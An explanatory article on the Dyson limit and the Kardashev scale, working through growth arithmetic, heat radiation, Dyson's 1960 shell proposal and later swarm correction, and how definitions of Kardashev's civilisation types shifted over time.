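# The Dyson limit and the Kardashev scale: how far can a civilisation's energy use grow?

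## What does it mean for energy use to have a ceiling?

The Dyson limit is the point at which a civilisation uses as much power as its star gives off. The Sun's power output, or luminosity, is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 18 trillion times what humanity uses now. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use, in three steps that correspond roughly to a planet, a star and a galaxy.

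Both ideas came out of the search for intelligent life elsewhere. Freeman Dyson, an English-born physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) where astronomers should look for technically advanced beings, besides listening for their radio signals. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astronomer, asked in 1964 how much power other civilisations could put into a transmission, and which of them a radio telescope on Earth could detect.

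People now read the two papers together as setting ceilings on energy use. Whether the papers do so depends on a little physics and arithmetic, and on what we mean by a ceiling.

### Power and energy

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food. A kettle draws 2,000 to 3,000 watts while it is on, and the energy it uses depends on how long it runs. The Dyson limit and the Kardashev scale both concern power.

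Statisticians usually report the world's energy use in exajoules per year (an exajoule, EJ, is 10^18 joules), which is a unit of power. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one exajoule per year equals 0.0317 terawatts (a terawatt, TW, is 10^12 watts). The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, gives total supply as 646 EJ in 2024 and 655 EJ in 2025 in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), or 20.5 TW and 20.8 TW. Shared equally, the 2025 figure is about 2,500 watts per person, 25 times the power each person gets from food.

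Other counts are lower. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, puts world energy use in 2025 at a little over 600 EJ, or about 19 TW, in its *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The two sources nearly agree on the combined total for coal, oil and gas, at around 520 EJ, so almost all of the difference comes from how much they count for renewables and nuclear power.

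Both totals measure primary energy, meaning energy as people take it from nature, before any losses. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that the Energy Institute counts all the energy stored in a fuel but, for renewables, only the electricity produced. They add that roughly two-thirds of primary energy is wasted before it can move a car or warm a home. Under this method, replacing a coal plant with solar panels lowers the world total even if electricity use stays the same.

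### Stocks and flows

Coal is a stock, a fixed amount in the ground, so what people burn this year they cannot burn next year. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a certain rate whether or not anyone collects it. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, describe this as the difference between a tank and a flow.

A stock of energy, such as a coalfield, limits the total energy people can get from it but not the power, since they could burn it in a century or, with enough furnaces, in a decade. A flow, such as sunlight, limits power because no one can collect it before it arrives. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) uses a figure of about 1.74 × 10^17 watts for the sunlight reaching Earth, which is 174,000 TW, or some 8,400 times present use. A civilisation could store sunlight in batteries or timber and then use the energy faster for a while, but its average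 use over time could not exceed the flow.

Nachtrieb and Smith tabulate the world's resources of coal, oil, natural gas and uranium, which add up to about 645,000 EJ, most of it coal. Resources are what geologists think exists, which is much more than what is worth digging up at today's prices. Seawater also contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that might one day fuel fusion reactors. It holds more than twenty million times as much energy as the other four together, but it is still a finite stock.

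A star has a finite stock of hydrogen, which limits the total energy it can release by fusion, and it burns that hydrogen at a natural rate. The Dyson limit is the most power a civilisation could collect from the star without changing that rate.

### Exponential growth and the time to a ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same fraction every year. If power use today is P0 and it grows at a rate r (0.01 for one percent a year), then after t years it is

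P(t) = P0 × e^(rt)

To find when use meets a ceiling Pmax, set P(t) equal to Pmax, divide both sides by P0, and take the natural logarithm, which undoes the exponential. The result is

t = ln(Pmax/P0) / r

Putting Pmax = 2 × P0 gives the doubling time, 0.693/r. At one percent a year, use doubles in about 69 years. (Strictly, a rise of one percent once a year corresponds to r = 0.00995, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

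World energy demand grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year over the decade before 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). If the ceiling were a thousand times present use, or about 20,800 TW, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, energy use growing at that rate would reach it in 493 years. This is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.91, divided by 0.014.

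Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 208,000 TW, extends the time to reach it by only 164 years, to 658 years. That time is ln(Pmax/P0)/r, and here ln(Pmax/P0) is ln(10,000), or 9.21. Multiplying Pmax by 10 adds ln(10), or about 2.3, to the logarithm, so a ceiling ten times higher always adds 2.3/r years, however high the ceiling was to begin with.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years to 1,000 times present use | Years to 10,000 times | Years added by a tenfold higher ceiling |
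|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 691 | 921 | 230 |
| 1.4% | 50 | 493 | 658 | 164 |
| 2% | 35 | 345 | 461 | 115 |
| 3% | 23 | 230 | 307 | 77 |

In the 1.4 percent example, energy use reaches half the ceiling in year 444 and the full ceiling 50 years later.

Errors in present energy use or in the ceiling therefore have fairly little effect on the date when growth reaches the ceiling. The IEA and the Energy Institute differ by about 9 percent on present use, which shifts the date by six years. A ceiling that is wrong by a factor of two shifts it by 50 years. The growth rate r matters much more, because halving it doubles the time to reach the ceiling. It is probably the first thing to question in a date of this kind.

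Stocks obey a similar rule. Under exponential growth, the total energy used by year t is (P0/r) × (e^(rt) − 1), and setting that equal to a stock R gives

t = ln(1 + rR/P0) / r

The 645,000 EJ of coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 1,000 years at 633 EJ a year, the rate Nachtrieb and Smith take as their starting point. If use grew by 1.4 percent a year, the same stock would last 195 years.

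All of this assumes that r stays the same for centuries, and no law requires it to. Even past growth may not have been exponential. Gurovich found that a straight line, with about 0.24 TW added each year, fits world energy use since 1965 as well as exponential growth of 2 percent a year does. At that linear rate, energy use would take about 85,000 years to reach the ceiling in the worked example.

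### Where used energy goes

The energy people use ends up as heat. A car engine turns petrol into heat and motion, and then the brakes, tyres and air turn the motion into heat as well. The light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it. A computer converts practically all of its electricity into heat. This heat is usually called waste heat, which is slightly misleading because the term includes energy that did something useful. Evans and Nam cite a chart of world transport in which 105 units of energy go in, almost all of it oil, and 20 come out as the movement of people and goods. The other 85 become heat straight away, and the 20 become heat by the time everything has stopped moving.

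There are small exceptions. Smelting aluminium stores some energy in the metal until it corrodes, and pumping water uphill stores some until the water runs down again. Radio waves and light that escape into space carry energy away without warming the Earth. Better machines can do a job with less energy, but the energy they use still ends up as heat.

On the ground, a hot object can pass its heat to the air or to water. A planet cannot, since it has nothing around it but vacuum. It has to radiate its heat away, and so does anything else in space. (A space station could throw hot matter overboard, but it would soon run out of things to throw.) The Stefan–Boltzmann law, after the nineteenth-century physicists Josef Stefan and Ludwig Boltzmann, gives the power that a surface radiates:

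P = σ × A × T^4

Here A is the area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero, so 0 °C is 273 K), and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The formula holds for an ideal radiator, and real surfaces emit somewhat less.

One square metre of surface at 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, radiates 459 watts. Radiating twice as much requires either twice the area or a temperature 1.19 times higher (the fourth root of two), which is 357 K, or 84 °C. A civilisation that can keep building outward can add area, but one that stays on the surface of a planet has a fixed area, so it can only get hotter, and people cannot live at 84 °C.

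Earth's temperature has settled at roughly the point where the planet radiates as much power as it absorbs from the Sun. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that fossil fuels and fusion add heat, so the planet must warm until it radiates the extra too. Solar power adds less heat, because most of the light that a panel catches would have warmed the ground anyway. Heat can therefore limit fuel use on a planet even if the fuel would never run out.

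### Three senses of "limit"

Writers on this subject use "limit" for three different claims, and a number that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

A physical maximum is the most that the laws of nature allow under stated conditions. Nachtrieb and Smith describe the sunlight that Earth intercepts as a "hard physical limit" for a civilisation that stays on its planet. That is true if the civilisation also uses only sunlight. One that fused deuterium from the oceans could exceed the 174,000 TW that Earth intercepts for a while, if it could tolerate the heat. Dropping one condition can therefore change the maximum greatly.

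A practical maximum is the most that anyone could reach with real machines, materials and budgets. Turning all of the 174,000 TW into useful power would require catching all the sunlight that reaches the planet with collectors that wasted nothing. Nachtrieb and Smith explicitly set aside the Shockley–Queisser limit, which caps the efficiency of an ordinary solar cell at about a third. Clouds, oceans and the need to grow food would lower the figure further, though it is hard to say how far for technology that is centuries off. Dyson likewise allowed that beings around a star might not use all of its light because they could not get enough matter to build with.

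A ceiling can also mean the level to which a civilisation's own growth would push it. Dyson needed this claim about behaviour because if a species could surround its star but never did, astronomers would have nothing to find. He expected civilisations to try because of "Malthusian pressures", named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that populations tend to grow until they press against their means of support. Dyson added the qualification "barring accidents", and wrote that he was describing what may have happened in other systems, not arguing that it would happen in ours.

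The behavioural claim can be false even if the other two are true. A species that stayed at 100 TW for a million years would break no law of physics, and its physical maximum would be the same as that of a species that had surrounded its star with collectors. The time formula cannot show whether the behavioural claim is true, because it assumes the growth that the claim is about.

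## How did Dyson turn the Sun's output into a limit?

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for radio signals from nearby stars. Dyson, who published his paper in *Science* the following year, wanted a method that would also work on beings who sent none. Green (2023), in *Hitting the Books*, quotes him saying in 1981 that "one ought to be looking at the uncooperative society". Such a society would still give off waste heat, but an astronomer many light years away could detect it only if there were a great deal of it. Dyson therefore had to estimate how far energy use would grow.

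### Why he expected old species

A star like the Sun shines steadily for about ten billion years, and Dyson thought that industrial development took only a few thousand. He concluded that any beings we observed would almost certainly have existed for millions of years and have technology far beyond ours.

Dyson's premise also depends on how long species last, which he did not discuss. If a species lasts ten million years and spends the first 3,000 of them growing, an astronomer observing it at a random moment has a 0.03 percent chance of seeing the growth phase. If it lasts only 10,000 years, the chance is 30 percent. The premise is safest for long-lived species, which astronomers are also most likely to find because they exist for longer.

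Dyson then adopted, as a "reasonable working hypothesis", the idea that an old species would have expanded its habitat to Malthusian limits. He needed actual quantities to calculate those limits, and nobody knew the conditions elsewhere, so he assumed that the beings had started in a solar system identical to ours.

### The supplies of matter and energy

According to Dyson, the supplies of matter and energy ultimately limit a technically advanced species. He worked in grams and ergs. An erg is 10^-7 joules, so one erg per second is 10^-7 watts.

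| Quantity | Dyson's figure | In SI units | Recalculated or current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human power use | 10^20 erg/s | 10^13 W (10 TW) | about 5 TW in 1965 |
| The Sun's luminosity | 4 × 10^33 erg/s | 4 × 10^26 W | 3.8 × 10^26 W |
| Matter humans draw on (the biosphere) | 5 × 10^19 g | 5 × 10^16 kg | – |
| Jupiter's mass | 2 × 10^30 g | 2 × 10^27 kg | 1.9 × 10^27 kg |
| Energy to take Jupiter apart | 10^44 erg | 10^37 J | at least 2 × 10^36 J |
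| Jupiter's mass spread over the shell | 200 g/cm² | 2,000 kg/m² | about 1,800 kg/m² |
| Temperature of the shell | 200–300 K | 200–300 K | about 280 K |

He called his figure for human power use generous, and it was, since extending the straight-line trend of 0.24 TW a year back from about 19 TW in 2025 gives just under 5 TW for 1965. Starting from half the power adds only one doubling time, or 69 years, to the time needed to reach the limit.

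Dyson said that an expansion of population and industry by a factor of 10^12 would take "say 3000 years" at an average growth rate of one percent. The formula t = ln(Pmax/P0)/r gives 27.6/0.01, or about 2,760 years. But his figures for the Sun's output (4 × 10^26 W) and humanity's energy use (10^13 W) differ by a larger factor, 4 × 10^13, which would take about 3,130 years at the same rate. After 3,000 years the species would be using a little over a quarter of the Sun's output.

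It isn't clear where Dyson got 10^12. The factor for matter, Jupiter's mass divided by the mass of the biosphere, is 4 × 10^10, which would take about 2,440 years to reach at one percent growth a year. Counting in powers of ten, 10^12 is roughly halfway between the factors for matter and energy, so he may have meant it to stand for both.

A species' use of matter need not grow in step with its use of energy. If it did, the species would be using all of Jupiter when it was using only a thousandth of its star's output. But a species can melt down its old machines and reuse the metal, whereas the energy it has used leaves as heat. This is probably why later writers have treated the Sun's output as the limit and Jupiter as building material.

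### Taking Jupiter apart

In 1960, Dyson asked in what sense anyone could make use of Jupiter's mass. He answered by estimating the energy needed to take the planet apart and the thickness of the shell its matter would form around the Sun.

He put the energy needed to "disassemble and rearrange" a planet of Jupiter's size at 10^37 J. The Sun radiates about 1.2 × 10^34 J in a year, so this is roughly 800 years of its entire output. He did not show his working, but a planet's gravitational binding energy gives a check. This is the energy it takes to pull every piece of the planet away from every other piece, against gravity, and for a ball of uniform density it is

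U = 3GM²/(5R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. For Jupiter, with a mass of 1.9 × 10^27 kg and a radius of 7 × 10^7 m, this comes to about 2 × 10^36 J, or 170 years of sunlight. The true figure is somewhat higher because Jupiter is denser towards its centre. The pieces also have to go into new orbits at various tilts, but their kinetic energy there would be only about 4 × 10^35 J. Dyson's figure is therefore three to five times what the physics strictly requires. He may have been allowing for waste, or just rounding to a power of ten.

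Dyson's own growth rate creates a problem. Under exponential growth, the total energy used up to a given year is very nearly P/r, where P is the power use in that year and r is the growth rate. At one percent a year, a species whose use has just reached the Sun's luminosity has therefore used only 100 years' worth of sunlight in total. That is not enough to take Jupiter apart, even by the lower estimate of 170 years' worth. The species could build thin collectors first. At one kilogram per square metre, a full set would need less than a thousandth of Jupiter's mass. Collecting enough energy for the thick shell would then take up to 800 years more, so Dyson's "few thousand years" still holds as an order of magnitude.

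To estimate the shell's thickness, Dyson spread Jupiter's mass over a sphere around the Sun at twice Earth's distance. The sphere has a radius of 3 × 10^11 m and an area, 4πr², of 1.1 × 10^24 m². Dividing 2 × 10^27 kg by this area gives about 1,800 kg per square metre, or 180 grams per square centimetre, which Dyson rounded to 200. He gave the thickness as two to three metres, which implies a density between that of wood and that of water. He did not discuss the fact that Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium. He thought such a shell could be made "comfortably habitable" and hold the machinery for using the sunlight that fell on its inner side.

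Dyson seems to have had both energy and living space in mind, although Green writes that his goal was energy rather than living space. The shell has the area of about two billion Earths. If people filled it until they were using all of the Sun's power at today's average of 2,500 watts each, the population would reach a Malthusian limit of 1.5 × 10^23, with about seven square metres per person.

Dyson found it remarkable that the time scale of industrial growth, the mass of Jupiter, the Sun's output and the thickness of a habitable layer were all of consistent orders of magnitude. The time scale probably adds little to the coincidence, because changing any of the other figures a thousandfold would move the date by less than 700 years. The match with Jupiter's mass is more striking, since Earth's mass spread over the same sphere would give only 5 kg per square metre, which might be enough for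 collectors but not for a habitable layer.

### The temperature of the shell

All the power that the Sun gives out has to leave through the outside of the shell, whatever the inhabitants do with it on the way. Dividing 3.8 × 10^26 W by 1.1 × 10^24 m² gives about 340 W per square metre. The Stefan–Boltzmann law then gives the temperature at which an ideal radiator gets rid of that much:

T = (L / (4πr²σ))^(1/4)

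Here L is the luminosity and r the radius of the shell. The answer is about 280 K, a few degrees above freezing.

The shell's temperature depends on its distance from the Sun, which Dyson took to be twice Earth's. A shell at Earth's distance has a quarter of the area, so each square metre must radiate four times as much, and the temperature rises to 393 K, or 120 °C. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* places the shell at Earth's orbit and describes its interior as habitable, but a closed shell there would be too hot to live in. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance, so Dyson's range of 200 to 300 K corresponds to shells between about 1.7 and 3.9 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

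An object's temperature also determines the wavelength at which it glows brightest. For an ideal radiator, this is 2,898/T microns (a micron is a millionth of a metre). At 280 K it is about 10 microns, in the infrared, while at the Sun's surface temperature of about 5,800 K it is near 0.5 microns, in visible light. From outside, an observer would see a large dark object in place of the star, giving off the same total power at a wavelength about twenty times longer.

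Earth's atmosphere lets through infrared light between 8 and 12 microns, and astronomers had already analysed radiation from Mars and Venus in that range. Dyson therefore thought that ground-based telescopes could begin the search. He doubted that the techniques of 1960 could survey the whole sky and suggested looking first for extra infrared around visible stars. A star might still be visible if its inhabitants had too little matter to enclose it completely, or if they had enclosed only one star of a pair.

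### Where the argument depends on growth

The calculations support only the conclusion that the Sun's full output is accessible in principle. One planet contains enough matter to surround the star, and moving it would take a large but finite amount of energy. A species whose energy use grew by one percent a year would go from 10 TW to the Dyson limit in about 3,100 years. The Sun's output is a limit in the sense that it is the largest flow of energy in the solar system, and a growing species would reach it soon on an astronomical time scale.

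Dyson assumed that energy use would keep growing, and his only reason was Malthusian pressure. Going from 10 TW to the Sun's output of 4 × 10^26 W takes 45 doublings, and world energy use has doubled about twice since 1965.

The growth rate matters much less for Dyson's purpose than it would for a forecast for Earth. At 0.1 percent a year, reaching the limit takes 31,000 years, and at 0.01 percent it takes 310,000. Both are short for a species that has been around for millions of years, so his conclusion could hold under almost any slowdown, as long as growth did not stop.

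Dyson did not claim that growth in our own system would continue ("I do not argue that this is what will happen"), yet a few paragraphs later he wrote that "any intelligent species should be found occupying an artificial biosphere" within a few thousand years of starting industrial development. Taken literally, that would include us, unless an accident intervened. He was more careful in a 1998 filmed interview, Web of Stories' *Detecting aliens through artificial sources of infra-red*, where he spoke of extraterrestrials "who are expansionist or have not controlled their populations". Some species may meet that condition and others may not, but astronomers need only a few that do.

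### Stapledon and Bernal

Dyson readily admitted that the idea of surrounding stars came from fiction. Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher and novelist, described it in *Star Maker* (1937), a history of intelligent life in the universe. The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon’s Cosmology of Peace* quotes the passage in which every solar system in a galaxy is "surrounded by a gauze of light traps", dimming the whole galaxy. In another passage, quoted by the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info, concentric rings of artificial worlds surround stars that have no natural planets, with thousands of worlds in the outer rings. These rings are much closer than a solid ball to what Dyson later said he meant.

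Dyson added the Malthusian pressure and the arithmetic to Stapledon's idea. After building its rings of worlds, the most advanced society in Stapledon's novel stops founding new ones, lets industry slow down and turns to mental life. It expands again much later because it decides that the galaxy needs more kinds of mind.

Another forerunner was J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer, who imagined in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that most of humanity would leave Earth for free-floating colonies. In a 1972 lecture, whose text Michael McNeil later posted to an online forum, Dyson said his ideas were "deeply influenced by" Bernal.

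### The letters to *Science*

Dyson wrote of Jupiter's mass "in a spherical shell revolving around the sun" and of an "artificial biosphere". He used "biosphere" to mean an inhabited region, but many readers pictured a ball. Bradbury (2001), who wrote about such structures for many years, recalled in a mailing-list message that *Science News Letter* described a "hollow ball" within a couple of weeks. Several people wrote to *Science* objecting that a solid sphere around a star would suffer intolerable stresses.

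They were right about the solid sphere. Each part of it is pulled towards the star, and only the parts near the equator of a revolving shell get any help from their motion. For a shell that doesn't revolve, the stress in the material is

S = GMρ/(2r)

where M is now the mass of the star, ρ the density of the material and r the radius. The thickness does not appear, because a thicker shell has more material to bear the load but also weighs more. At twice Earth's distance, a shell with the density of water would have to withstand about 2 × 10^11 pascals, more than a hundred times what strong steel can take.

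A second problem, which Wright (2020) works through in detail in *Dyson Spheres*, is that the star's gravity exerts no net force on a uniform sphere around it, wherever the star is inside the sphere. Nothing would hold the sphere in place, so a small push could set it drifting until it hit the star, unless its inhabitants kept correcting its position.

Dyson replied in the same year. According to Wright's summary, he agreed that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible" and said he had envisaged a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. An object in orbit is in free fall, so it needs no strength to hold itself up against the star's pull. According to daviddarling.info, Dyson had in mind more than 100,000 objects in a layer about a million kilometres thick. With only 100,000, each would have to be nearly four million kilometres across to leave no gaps.

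People now usually call this arrangement a Dyson swarm, and use "Dyson sphere" for any set of structures that intercepts most or all of a star's light. Wright thinks Kardashev was probably the first to use "Dyson sphere" in print, in 1964.

The correction does not change the limit. Dyson pointed out in his reply that the infrared emission did not depend on how or why anyone built the swarm, and neither does the Sun's output. He added that finding extra infrared around a star would not by itself prove that anyone lived there. In a 1966 paper he returned to dismantling planets. He later explained in Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere* that the method was to spin the planet faster and faster with a planet-sized electric motor until its equator flew off. He said he was "merely pointing out that the aliens might in fact have done that". It is harder to say whether anyone could build a swarm than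 whether one would hold together.

### Shklovskii and Sagan's version

Also in 1966, the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii and the American astronomer Carl Sagan published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, which brought the growth argument to a wider public. According to *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, they calculated that energy demand growing by a third of one percent a year would exceed the sunlight falling on Earth by a factor of 100,000 within 2,500 years.

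The reported numbers are inconsistent. Growth of a third of a percent a year for 2,500 years multiplies demand by about 4,200. Starting from Dyson's 10 TW, demand would need to rise more than a billionfold to reach 100,000 times Earth's sunlight. That would take about 6,400 years at the stated rate, or growth of 0.85 percent a year to get there in 2,500. One reader of the site suggested that the intended rate was one percent, but that overshoots by a factor of about 40. The error may be in the book or in the retelling.

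Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so 100,000 times Earth's sunlight is only about 1/22,000 of the total. At 0.85 percent a year, energy use would take roughly another 1,200 years to grow from that level to the Sun's full output.

### What Dyson said about it later

Dyson's later comments are not entirely consistent, but they make sense if he was serious about the search and never much attached to the structure. In a 2007 interview, which Ghodsee published in *In Memoriam*, he said that looking for infrared sources "was a serious proposal". Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) quotes a 2008 interview in which he called the sphere "a little joke". He told the online journal Glass Bead that he had been interested in a new way to look for aliens, not in the engineering, and that any name on the object ought to be Stapledon's.

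Dyson did not treat the limit as a goal. In October 2019, a few months before Dyson died, Nadis asked him whether humanity should work towards harnessing all of a star's energy (Nadis, 2020, *Freeman Dyson on Human Space Settlement*). "You always have a choice", Dyson replied. He preferred "lots of little expeditions" to one huge construction, and compared them to the voyages of the Polynesians, who crossed the Pacific in small groups with their chickens and pigs.

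## What does the Kardashev scale measure, and is any of its types a limit?

Kardashev set out his scale in *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1964), a five-page paper about radio. He wanted to know how powerful a transmitter another civilisation would need for astronomers on Earth to detect its signal, and how much information it could send. The three types of civilisation are a small part of that calculation.

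### Broadcasting to strangers

A civilisation that does not know where its listeners are has to transmit in every direction. By the time the signal has travelled a distance R, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πR², so an antenna with a collecting area A receives a power of

S = P × A / (4πR²)

where P is the power of the transmitter. The receiver also picks up noise. To stand out from it, each bit of information has to bring in an energy of roughly kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the noise temperature of the receiver. The most information that can arrive is therefore about S/kT bits per second.

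Kardashev estimated that humanity had about 10^14 bits of information in 1964, counting 100 million publications of a million bits each. Suppose a civilisation on the far side of the Galaxy, 100,000 light years away, broadcast that much to us, and we received it with a noise temperature of 10 K and an antenna of 100,000 square metres. Kardashev thought engineers could build an antenna that size within about twenty years. If the senders used 4 × 10^12 W, all the power humanity had in 1964, one bit would arrive roughly every hour and the full broadcast would take 12 billion years. With 4 × 10^26 W, the output of the Sun, it would take about an hour.

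Attracting the attention of an unknown civilisation takes far more power than communicating with one once both sides have found each other and can aim their antennas. In Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), the English translation of a Soviet book from 1969, L. M. Gindilis calculated that a 1,000-kilowatt transmitter would need about 40 minutes to transmit a 100-word message over 1,000 light years, using 700 kilowatt-hours of electricity at a cost of 28 roubles.

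According to Space.com's *The Kardashev scale*, Kardashev's cut-off for Type II is the power needed to send a detectable signal. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, writes that Kardashev expected Type II and III civilisations to transmit and civilisations like ours to listen.

### The three types and the growth calculation

Kardashev described Type I as a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", using about 4 × 10^12 W. Type II was "a civilization capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", about 4 × 10^26 W, and he gave building a Dyson sphere as an example. Type III was a civilisation with energy "on the scale of its own galaxy", about 4 × 10^37 W.

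He knew that the higher figures would look extravagant, so he worked out how long growth would take to reach them. At one percent a year, t = ln(Pmax/P0)/r gives ln(10^14)/0.01, or about 3,200 years, for Type II, and ln(10^25)/0.01, or about 5,800 years, for Type III. The Galaxy gives out roughly 10^11 times as much light as the Sun, but under exponential growth that adds only 2,500 years. (The later date cannot be right for a real civilisation, because nothing travels faster than light and the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.)

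Kardashev called his estimates tentative. He repeated the growth calculation in his chapter of Kaplan's book, this time at four percent a year, which was closer to actual growth in the 1960s. At that rate, humanity's energy use would pass the sunlight that Earth receives in 240 years, the Sun's output in 800 and the Galaxy's in 1,500. The 240-year figure implies that he took Earth's sunlight to be about 5 × 10^16 W. The modern value of 1.74 × 10^17 W gives 272 years.

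He presented these dates as "curious paradoxes". If the matter used by humanity grew at the same four percent, it would exceed the mass of ten million galaxies in 2,000 years. He concluded that exponential growth was "a transient phase" which natural factors would restrain, and guessed that it could last about another 1,000 years. By 1969, then, he did not expect any civilisation to reach Type III by the date he had calculated. He thought that a civilisation would still be healthy after exponential growth ended, even if its knowledge grew by only a constant amount each year.

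### How Type I changed its meaning

Under the 1964 definition, humanity was already a Type I civilisation, and it now uses about five times as much power as it did then. But most people who write about the scale today say that humanity has not reached Type I.

Nielsen traces the change largely to Sagan's *The Cosmic Connection* (1973). Sagan wrote that the gaps between the types were "a factor of about ten billion in each instance". Kardashev's gaps were factors of 10^14 between Types I and II and 10^11 between Types II and III, so Sagan had already moved Type I up by a factor of several thousand. He then proposed 10^16 W for a Type 1.0 civilisation, 10^17 W for Type 1.1, and so on.

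Sagan gave no reason for choosing 10^16 W. Robert Gray, an American researcher who traced the history of the scale in 2020, thought that Sagan wanted an even series of 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 W, and that he may have had Earth's sunlight in mind. The earliest explicit link to sunlight Gray found was in a 1994 paper by the astronomer Guillermo Lemarchand, who described Type I as both close to present-day civilisation and equal in power to the sunlight falling on Earth, although that sunlight has more than 10,000 times the power that civilisation uses.

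By 2008 the American physicist Michio Kaku was defining Type I civilisations as those "utilizing all the sunlight that strikes their planet", and imagining they might control earthquakes and build cities on the ocean. Nielsen finds these ideas worthwhile but notes that Kardashev never proposed them.

Three figures are therefore in use for Type I. The lowest, 4 × 10^12 W, is humanity's power use in 1964. The highest, 1.74 × 10^17 W, is the total sunlight reaching Earth, calculated by multiplying the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun (1,361 W per square metre) by Earth's cross-sectional area (1.28 × 10^14 square metres). Sagan's figure, 10^16 W, is 17 times smaller than that and is not based on any physical quantity. Humanity now uses 20 TW, which is five times the lowest figure, 1/500 of Sagan's and 1/8,700 of the highest.

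The exact definition of Type I matters when asking how far energy use can grow, because under one definition we passed it decades ago and under another we would have to multiply our power by thousands to reach it. The difference probably doesn't matter to an astronomer deciding what to look for, since, as one reader of Nielsen's article pointed out, the types are many orders of magnitude apart.

### The K value

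Sagan's decimals correspond to the formula

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts and log10 P is the power to which 10 must be raised to give P. For 20 TW, P is 2 × 10^13, log10 P is 13.30, and K is 7.30/10, or 0.73. The IEA's 20.8 TW and the Energy Institute's 19 TW both round to the same value.

People usually credit the formula to Sagan, but Gray found no equation in Sagan's book, and the earliest he could find was in a Wikipedia article from November 2004. Sagan also described his types by the power a civilisation uses "for interstellar communication", a restriction almost everyone has since dropped. Sagan did not follow it himself, since his rating of humanity as about Type 0.7 is right only if it counts all the power people used for any purpose.

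The Kardashev scale is logarithmic. Each step of 0.1 in K multiplies power by ten, and a step of 0.01 raises it by 26 percent, so K = 0.73 corresponds to about 0.2 percent of Type 1 power. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) gives K values of 0.58 for 1800 and 0.61 for 1900. Between 1900 and 2024, energy use grew about fourteenfold, while K rose by only 0.12.

Gray extended the scale in both directions. His Type 0 uses 10^6 W, about the power of large animals or groups of them (a blue whale swimming hard uses nearly half a megawatt). Kardashev had stopped at galaxies, but Gray's Type 4 uses 10^46 W, within about a factor of a hundred of the light output of the whole observable universe. Gray also made similar scales for population, stored information and the mass of everything a civilisation has built.

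| Type | Kardashev, 1964 | Decimal scale | Nearest natural quantity | K of that quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10^12 W | 10^16 W | Sunlight reaching Earth, 1.74 × 10^17 W | 1.12 |
| II | 4 × 10^26 W | 10^26 W | The Sun's luminosity, 3.8 × 10^26 W | 2.06 |
| III | 4 × 10^37 W | 10^36 W | The Milky Way's luminosity, 0.9 to 2.6 × 10^37 W | 3.09 to 3.14 |

Round numbers simplify the scale but weaken its link to real objects. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) calls the distinctions arbitrary and notes that a civilisation would need only about a quarter of the Sun's output to reach Type II on the decimal scale. Rounding also changes the projected dates. Starting from 2015 and using Kardashev's one percent growth rate, Gray calculated that humanity would reach Type 1 in 2654 and Type 2 in 4968. Kardashev's own figures give 5164 for Type II. Replacing 4 × 10^26 W with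 10^26 W accounts for about 140 of the 196 years between the two Type II dates.

### Whose star, and whose power?

Kardashev defined Type II both in words, as the energy of a civilisation's "own star", and in watts. The two definitions agree only for stars about as bright as the Sun. A civilisation that caught all the light from a red dwarf a thousand times dimmer than the Sun would meet the definition in words, but its power would be only 3.8 × 10^23 W, a K value of 1.76. One that lived near a supergiant 100,000 times brighter than the Sun could reach the Type II figure in watts with a thousandth of a percent of the star's light. Nielsen thinks a stated number of watts is the better definition. Ćirković (2015), who reviewed the scale's first fifty years, disagrees. Because most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun, he would not read the energy figures literally, and he thinks a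 milestone matters only for what it indicates about a civilisation's abilities in its own surroundings.

Nielsen also finds Kardashev's types ambiguous about the source of the energy. A civilisation might use as much power as a star gives off but get it from something other than a star, such as a great many fusion reactors. On a strict reading of Kardashev's words, it would not be Type II, because the energy has to come from the civilisation's own star. But Kardashev described Type III more loosely, as energy "on the scale of" a galaxy, which seems to allow any source.

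In *Entering Space* (1999), the American aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin moved further from the original scale by defining the types by territory. His Type I civilisation has mastered its planet, his Type II its solar system, and his Type III its galaxy. Suppose a civilisation settled all of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars and used 20 TW at each one. It would be Type III by Zubrin's definition, but its total power would be 2 × 10^24 W, about half a percent of the Sun's output, which gives a K value of only 1.83. The reader who found Nielsen too pedantic gave the example of the galactic society in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which fills the Galaxy without using anything near the full energy of its stars.

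### A tool for searching

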